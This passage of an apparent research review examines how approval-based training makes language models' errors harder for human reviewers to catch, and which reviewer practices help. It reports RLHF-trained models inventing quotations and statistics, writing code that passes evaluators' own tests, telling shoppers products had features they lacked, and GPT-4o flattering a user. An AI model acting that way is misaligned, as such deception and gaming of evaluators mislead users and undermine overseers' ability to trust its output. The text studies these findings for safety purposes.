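| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

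Evaluators approved more of the models' work after training, although it was hardly more often correct. They also accepted far more of the wrong answers. In the first row, they made the wrong decision 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, because otherwise the trained model might have looked more misleading just by failing on different questions. The reading questions had only two possible answers, so when both versions were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer and differed only in how they argued for it. That makes the reading task close to a fixed-error design. The comparison is looser for programs, since two wrong programs can contain different bugs. Each row of the table includes only about 100 questions that both versions got wrong, so the exact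 size of the increases is uncertain.

Evaluators seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the Chatbot Arena version. Combined with the second row of the table, this implies that evaluators approved about nine more wrong answers per hundred outputs and almost no more right ones. More lenient evaluators would have approved more of both.

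Evaluators were still trying to find errors. They spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the earlier ones, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes in both cases, so the time spent is little evidence of effort. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

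In the three set-ups, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model, so the result also doesn't depend on a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, false approvals rose much less and the models answered more questions correctly. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

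### How much of the effect is polish?

Surface polish explains little of the increase, because training changed what the models said as well as how they said it.

In the reading task, both the untrained and trained models made up evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. One question was about redirecting money to open-access journals. The untrained model defended the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' income. The trained model defended the same answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The made-up statistics were substantive errors, but an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

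Training also made the model's arguments more consistent. In one case, the untrained model began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which gave the evaluator an obvious reason for doubt. Such contradictions were rarer after training, and the remaining flaws were often subtle errors about cause and effect. Consistency is closer to polish, because a contradiction can make readers suspicious, as a misspelling does. But removing a contradiction changes the argument's logic, so it isn't polish in the strict sense.

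After training, the model's wrong programs were less tidy. They had fewer helper functions, which split a program into named parts, and higher cyclomatic complexity, meaning more branching paths through the code. Evaluators struggled to follow the logic and relied more on running their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests for its puzzle but every test its evaluator wrote. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test its evaluator wrote.

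The trained model also avoided some mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as code that might read past the end of a list. So its programs were wrong in ways that quick checks didn't reveal. Evaluators found errors more easily when they could follow the program, which supports the earlier section's case for readable code.

The reward for programs never depended on how the code looked, so training did not push the model to keep it tidy. If human reviewers had read and rated the programs, training might have made the code tidier instead. The programming result shows that a model can learn to get past a predictable check, and it would probably learn to get past a fixed checklist too.

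### Problems with the set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) examined the published code and found two serious problems with the reading task. The reward models scored each argument without seeing the passage it was about, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training saw only a shortened version of the passage. According to an AI model that compared the short and full versions, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

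A model in this position can do little except guess and argue well for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the training with the full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) that could handle them, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model and instructions but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passages accounted for most of the improvement.

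Wen and colleagues said the limits were deliberate, because human raters often lack the time or information to check an answer. That is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since the evaluators in the experiment couldn't read the whole passage in three minutes either. It is a weaker defence of the shortened passages, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a text would give it the full text.

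Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so we don't know whether their corrected model's wrong answers were more convincing. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to catch, as may have happened with Google's translations. But fewer errors would get past evaluators overall. If evaluators still approved 70% of the wrong answers from a model that is right 72% of the time, about 20 of every 100 outputs would be both wrong and approved. Before training, when the corrected model was right 49% of the time, the figure would have been about 24 if evaluators had approved 47% of its wrong answers.

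The programming task had milder versions of the same problems. The set-up cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the limit encouraged dense code, which could also explain why the programs became harder to read.

The original evaluators had the full passages, and the trained models' wrong answers fooled them more often. So the experiment is good evidence that training makes errors more convincing when the reward carries no information about correctness, but poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training, where the reward usually carries some.

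### Do ratings reward a confident tone?

Approval training could also hide errors by making models' answers sound more confident. In the experiment on assertiveness, Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive people thought a text was and how highly they rated its quality. Complex language had a weaker correlation with quality, at 0.53. These correlations don't show whether assertiveness raises ratings or whether good answers seem more assertive.

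The researchers also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when people rated the two equally good. This may mean that RLHF increased Llama's assertiveness more than its quality, but the models also differed in size and training data, and Cohere had trained Command on human preferences using a different method. Two of the three researchers worked for Cohere. They call the evidence preliminary, but it at least shows that a model can earn good ratings while sounding less assertive than Llama.

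The evidence about the reward models themselves is better. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. Training on these scores would encourage a model to drop hedges, but not to add phrases such as "I'm certain". Dropping hedges may be enough to mislead readers, since people in an earlier experiment relied on plain statements almost as much as on confident ones. Zhou and colleagues, who ran that experiment, attribute the models' overconfidence to human raters' dislike of uncertainty.

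The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a public ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five gave higher scores to wrong answers stated plainly than to wrong answers with the hedge. When the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

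Developers can reduce this bias. Fein and colleagues found the pattern of internal activity that separates hedged answers from plain ones and removed it from each reward model. Afterwards, the models tended to prefer plain answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. However, correcting one bias can create another. Several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers, marked down correct answers for being long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a penalty for length may also strip out hedges and so make a model sound more confident, though the researchers didn't test this directly.

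These are tests of automatic scores, so they show what training rewards but not how many errors people miss.

### More polish and less accuracy

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer legal questions, using a score computed by a formula as the reward. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got 4 right that it had previously answered wrong. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon. Human readers might well have found the new answers more professional, but no people rated them.

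Models trained for approval may also agree with whatever the user believes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". This kind of error is hard for the user to notice, whether or not the reply is polished, because it matches what they already think.

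### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested with human participants what happens when people later learn that an answer was wrong. They trained two versions of a small shopping assistant, using a larger AI model in place of human raters. For one version, the rater judged each conversation as soon as it ended. For the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs.

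Two hundred people then shopped with one of the assistants. They couldn't see the products' features and had to ask the assistant about them. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product had the feature they needed. Buyers could then return the product, which gave the researchers a measure of regret.

| When the rater judged during training | First rating, out of 5 | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
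|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After seeing a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer either one. But the assistant trained on immediate ratings had often told shoppers what they wanted to hear, such as that a television had the resolution they had asked for. Shoppers couldn't check these claims, so the experiment shows that approval can hide errors, but it doesn't measure how well careful reviewers would find them.

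A follow-up by the same team, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), measured how often an AI assistant made such claims before and after approval training. When its information showed that a product lacked the requested feature, the assistant said the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When its information didn't cover the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the assistant took to be true, and concluded that training had mostly changed what it told customers.

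After that training, the assistant made more unsupported claims and more statements that were true but misleading. It also used more vague qualifiers, so it wasn't uniformly more assertive. A reader who treats hedges as a sign of honesty could therefore be misled by this assistant too.

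## Which reviewers are less affected, and what restores careful checking?

The shoppers in the last experiment couldn't check what the assistant told them about a television. Reviewers usually can, and some have years of training that should help. But expertise can mean knowing the subject, having spent years in the job or being used to AI tools, and these don't protect reviewers equally well.

### Knowing the subject

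Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields and asked them to watch for errors. Some had a false premise, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (they were searching for gold). Students missed fewer errors in their own field, but they still missed some even when the wrong word was in bold and underlined, so they are unlikely to have skipped over it. Cantor and Marsh think that experts, like everyone else, often judge whether a statement sounds right instead of recalling the fact.

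Doctors miss errors in their own field too. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty AI-drafted replies to patients. Peer reviewers missed a similar share, 70%, of the major errors in human-written trial reports, so the study doesn't show that AI drafts are especially hard to check.

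Experts may also not think to check some things. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten researchers tested an AI system on questions from their own fields. Only one deliberately checked the citations, while the others came across wrong ones by accident. The paper suggests that the experts may have been short of time and unaware that AI models often make up references.

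### Years in the job

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each scan came with a rating that the radiologists thought an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
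|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong. The suggestions were single ratings without prose, so this is evidence of deference to a machine, not of an effect of polish. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

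In two experiments described below, one with 150 developers and one with 29, years of experience did not predict who found the planted flaws, though in the smaller one, more experienced developers were slightly more confident in their reviews.

None of these experiments varied polish. Atlassian's did, and its managers seemed unaffected, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect.

### Being used to AI

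NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's advice, and these doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't fully protect them from the errors.

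Other researchers have tried teaching people which kinds of question an AI model tends to get wrong, with little effect on overreliance. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) argues that this is partly because of how researchers measured success. Someone who rightly ignores the AI may still not know the answer, so their accuracy doesn't improve. The paper instead measures how well people predict when the AI will fail, which is closer to what a reviewer does, and finds the teaching more promising on that measure.

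### Attitudes towards AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves. Each person judged whether the figures for ten tables were correct. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

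A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People aged 35 and over also missed fewer errors than younger people, as in Atlassian's experiment.

The sceptics also raised more false alarms, so they were at least partly just more willing to object. That helped here because most of the scored figures were wrong. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting every figure. Scepticism would help less in a draft with few errors. Beck and colleagues also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed from the others in ways the analysis didn't adjust for.

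The researchers did assign three other conditions at random:

- Some people had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones.
- Some people saw three wrong figures at the start and others saw three right ones. This made no clear difference to how they judged the rest.
- Some people could earn a bonus of 75p for finishing in the top 10%. This didn't improve their accuracy.

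Beck and colleagues treat the extra typing as harmful and suggest that one group judge the figures while another corrects them. But the people who had to type were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%) because they also raised fewer false alarms. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found no difference in accuracy. Having to supply a better figure may stop people from objecting when they can't find one. Requiring a correction is a poor rule where missed errors do serious harm, but a reasonable one where false alarms waste a lot of time.

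The kind of error mattered much more than any of these conditions. People caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required knowing the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. More care helps with the first two kinds, but not much with errors that a reviewer lacks the knowledge to see.

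The results for the first three figures are a little surprising, because Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* (2010) that people noticed more faulty questions when these were more common. Three wrong figures may be too few to change how people read.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

A single instruction produced the largest gain of any remedy. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a code change with two planted security flaws. The code wrote users' private details into an error message and protected passwords with MD5, a method attackers can break quickly. Some reviewers received no special instructions, and others learned that the researchers were interested in security problems. Two more groups also received a security checklist, either a general one or a short one written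 for this change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the leaked details | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Reviewers without the instruction often said they had been looking at something else. One reported "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". This fits the earlier finding that most problems raised in code reviews concern how easy the code is to read and change, and suggests that reviewers tend to focus on style unless told to look for something else.

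Braz and colleagues don't report how often reviewers raised false alarms, so some of the gain could come from them being quicker to object. That is unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 46%, because reviewers had to identify the actual flaw. The instruction couldn't give reviewers knowledge they lacked, and several who missed the weak password protection said they hadn't known that MD5 was unsafe. Such an instruction also depends on someone knowing in advance which errors matter. Reviewers looking for security flaws may miss other bugs, but the experiment didn't test this.

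Broader reviewer training has done less. Only one of the ten trials in Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* measured error detection. In that trial, by Schroter and colleagues, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of the nine planted errors, while untrained reviewers found 2.7. ASAPbio, which promotes open peer review, reports that the benefit had disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers spent no more time on each paper but recommended rejection more often, so the training may have made them somewhat harsher as well as slightly better at finding errors.

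### Checklists

In Braz and colleagues' experiment, the checklists added almost nothing to the effect of the instruction, even when the list covered exactly the flaws in the code. The tailored list may have helped with the weak password protection (68% compared with 61%), but the gap could easily be due to chance. About 40% of participants with a checklist thought it had helped.

A checklist may even make reviewers miss more errors. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklistbased and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, had twenty computer science students inspect a 156-line program with 18 planted bugs. Ten used a checklist and ten read however they liked. The researchers report no significant difference between the groups, but they compared imaginary teams made by combining the students. Individually, the students without a checklist found 46% of the bugs on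 average, and those with one found 33%. A standard t-test on the twenty individual scores gives a p-value of about .005. False alarms were nearly equal, at 3.0 and 2.9 per student, so the checklist group found fewer bugs without being more cautious. They also spent less time, 42 minutes against 59, perhaps because they stopped when they reached the end of the list.

Other experiments with checklists for programmers have had mixed results. Braz and colleagues mention one in which students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, and two in which checklists made no difference. For journals, the Cochrane review found that emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist hardly changed how completely papers reported their methods and results. The share of required items adequately reported rose by 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 2-point fall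 to a 6-point rise.

A checklist probably helps most when it includes a question the reviewer wouldn't have asked. Someone reviewing the ward report might benefit from "Is there a comparison group?", because the report doesn't mention one. That question would do little for a reviewer who already knows to ask it, or who ticks the box without looking.

### Marking doubtful passages and showing the source

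Hedges help people find errors only if they are attached to the incorrect claims. Otherwise, as the puzzle experiment showed, they mostly make people warier. Cantor and Marsh's work with bold type suggests that people can also look straight at a marked error and still accept it. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of a similar remedy, which planned to enrol 50 participants from January 2026. Doctors see how accurate the AI usually is and a colour that shows its confidence in each case.

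A tool can show reviewers what they need to check a claim, instead of marking the doubtful parts. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third read an explanation by an AI model that the researchers had told to justify the answer. The rates in the table are approximate because they are worked out from each group's average accuracy and acceptance.

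| What people could see | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 74% | 9% | 1.97 | 0.35 | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs from it | 81% | 16% | 1.87 | 0.07 | 33 seconds |
| An AI's explanation | 40% | 2% | 1.83 | 1.16 | 25 seconds |

People given the explanation, the article or the short extracts could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The explanation made people much more willing to accept the answer, so they caught about half as many errors as people with the article. The short extracts made people somewhat less willing to accept it.

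The extracts saved time with little loss of accuracy, but they didn't improve anyone's judgment. When answers drew on several parts of the article, people with the whole text were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. The participants came from the general public and had no stake in the data, so professionals may be harder to persuade. Still, a polished justification from a second AI seems a poor safeguard against the first one's errors.

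### Plainer formatting

The evidence for removing a draft's formatting before review is indirect. Yeung's students corrected more planted errors in untidied forms, and Atlassian's reviewers reported more in the rough proposal. But in both experiments the researchers polished a rough version, so neither tested removing polish from a finished document. Atlassian's polish also included business language, which would remain if the headings and bullet points were removed. Removing the layout from code would probably make bugs harder to find, as bad indentation did in Albayrak and Davenport's experiment.

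Changing what reviewers believe about a draft may work as well as changing its appearance. Atlassian's "Early Draft" label restored people's willingness to give feedback, but it may not have restored their ability to find errors.

### Starting from an automated review

A reviewer can also ask an AI tool for a list of problems and work from that. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 developers, all with professional experience. They reviewed six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version, and the researchers had planted 48 issues across the twelve versions. About two-thirds to three-quarters of the issues were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code, and the rest were bugs.

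The developers did some reviews from scratch. They started others from a review by GPT-4, or from one that listed every planted issue and that the researchers presented as automated. Each condition had 24 reviews.

| Measure | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
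| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

With GPT-4's review, the developers reported more issues but no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the extra issues GPT-4 raised as less serious, on average, than the planted ones or those reviewers found on their own. The automated reviews also didn't save time. The differences in time and confidence were small enough to be due to chance, and with 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

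GPT-4 found 42% of the planted issues by itself. The developers kept 89% of its points, mostly commented on the lines it had picked out, and added little to its list. If they had found their usual half of the issues independently and then added GPT-4's, they would have reached about 71%. The real figure would be lower, since people and AI tend to find the same easy issues, but reviewers may still miss issues they would have found if they hadn't read the AI's list first.

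Existing comments can help in other circumstances. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people found more bugs of certain kinds when they could see earlier reviewers' comments. The developers in Tufano's experiment also used a model from 2023, and today's models find more bugs.

### Forming a view first

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before they read the automated one. It's a sensible inference from where the developers looked, but no group in their experiment worked in that order.

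People who form a view first can still be swayed by an AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people shifted their initial guesses towards an AI model's guess, with no gain in overall accuracy, though they shifted less when the AI was wrong. They were also better at overcoming a wrong guess when they could see the AI's arguments for it. In 20 of the 72 conversations in which people overcame a wrong guess, the model's reply during the experiment had supported the right answer.

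This experiment didn't compare guessing first with starting from the AI's answer, but the order of work is easy to change. A reviewer who writes down the problems they find before opening the AI's list has a record of what they noticed alone and can see which of the AI's points are new.

### AI as a second reader

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired or worry about offending a colleague, and it can check every sum in a report. In Litvak's benchmark of psychology papers, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all eleven set-ups together caught 93 because different systems missed different errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Most set-ups cost up to 40 cents a paper, while one commercial service cost about $50 and caught 57.

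Pooling raises detection, but it may raise false alarms at least as fast. The eleven set-ups wrote 3,641 comments on ten papers, or 364 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, and a few set-ups accounted for most of the gain, but someone still has to sort the real problems from the rest. An AI model did the scoring, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions by hand.

People and AI models find different errors too. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how cancer papers presented their results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each caught one, a miscalculated percentage like the one in the ward report, and the other models caught none. But three of the models found one to three errors that the human had missed. Two models also reported errors that they had made up or distorted. The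 models tended to list the same limitations, while the human experts' lists differed from one another, so a second AI may add less than a second expert.

Style can sway AI reviewers as well. In the experiments described earlier, GPT-4 caught fewer false news items after ChatGPT had made them sound more convincing, and reward models favoured wrong answers stated without hedging. Litvak's benchmark used only one version of each flawed paper, so it is unclear whether the systems it tested would catch more of those 100 errors in rougher prose.
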